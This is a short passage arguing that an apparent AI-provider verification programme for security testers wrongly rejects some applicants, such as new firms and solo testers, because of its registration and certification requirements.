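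Verification programmes also wrongly reject some applicants, who may lose far more than one answer. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. An honest firm that opened six months ago would fail, and so would an experienced tester who works alone, because individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but that will not help applicants whose type of business is ineligible.
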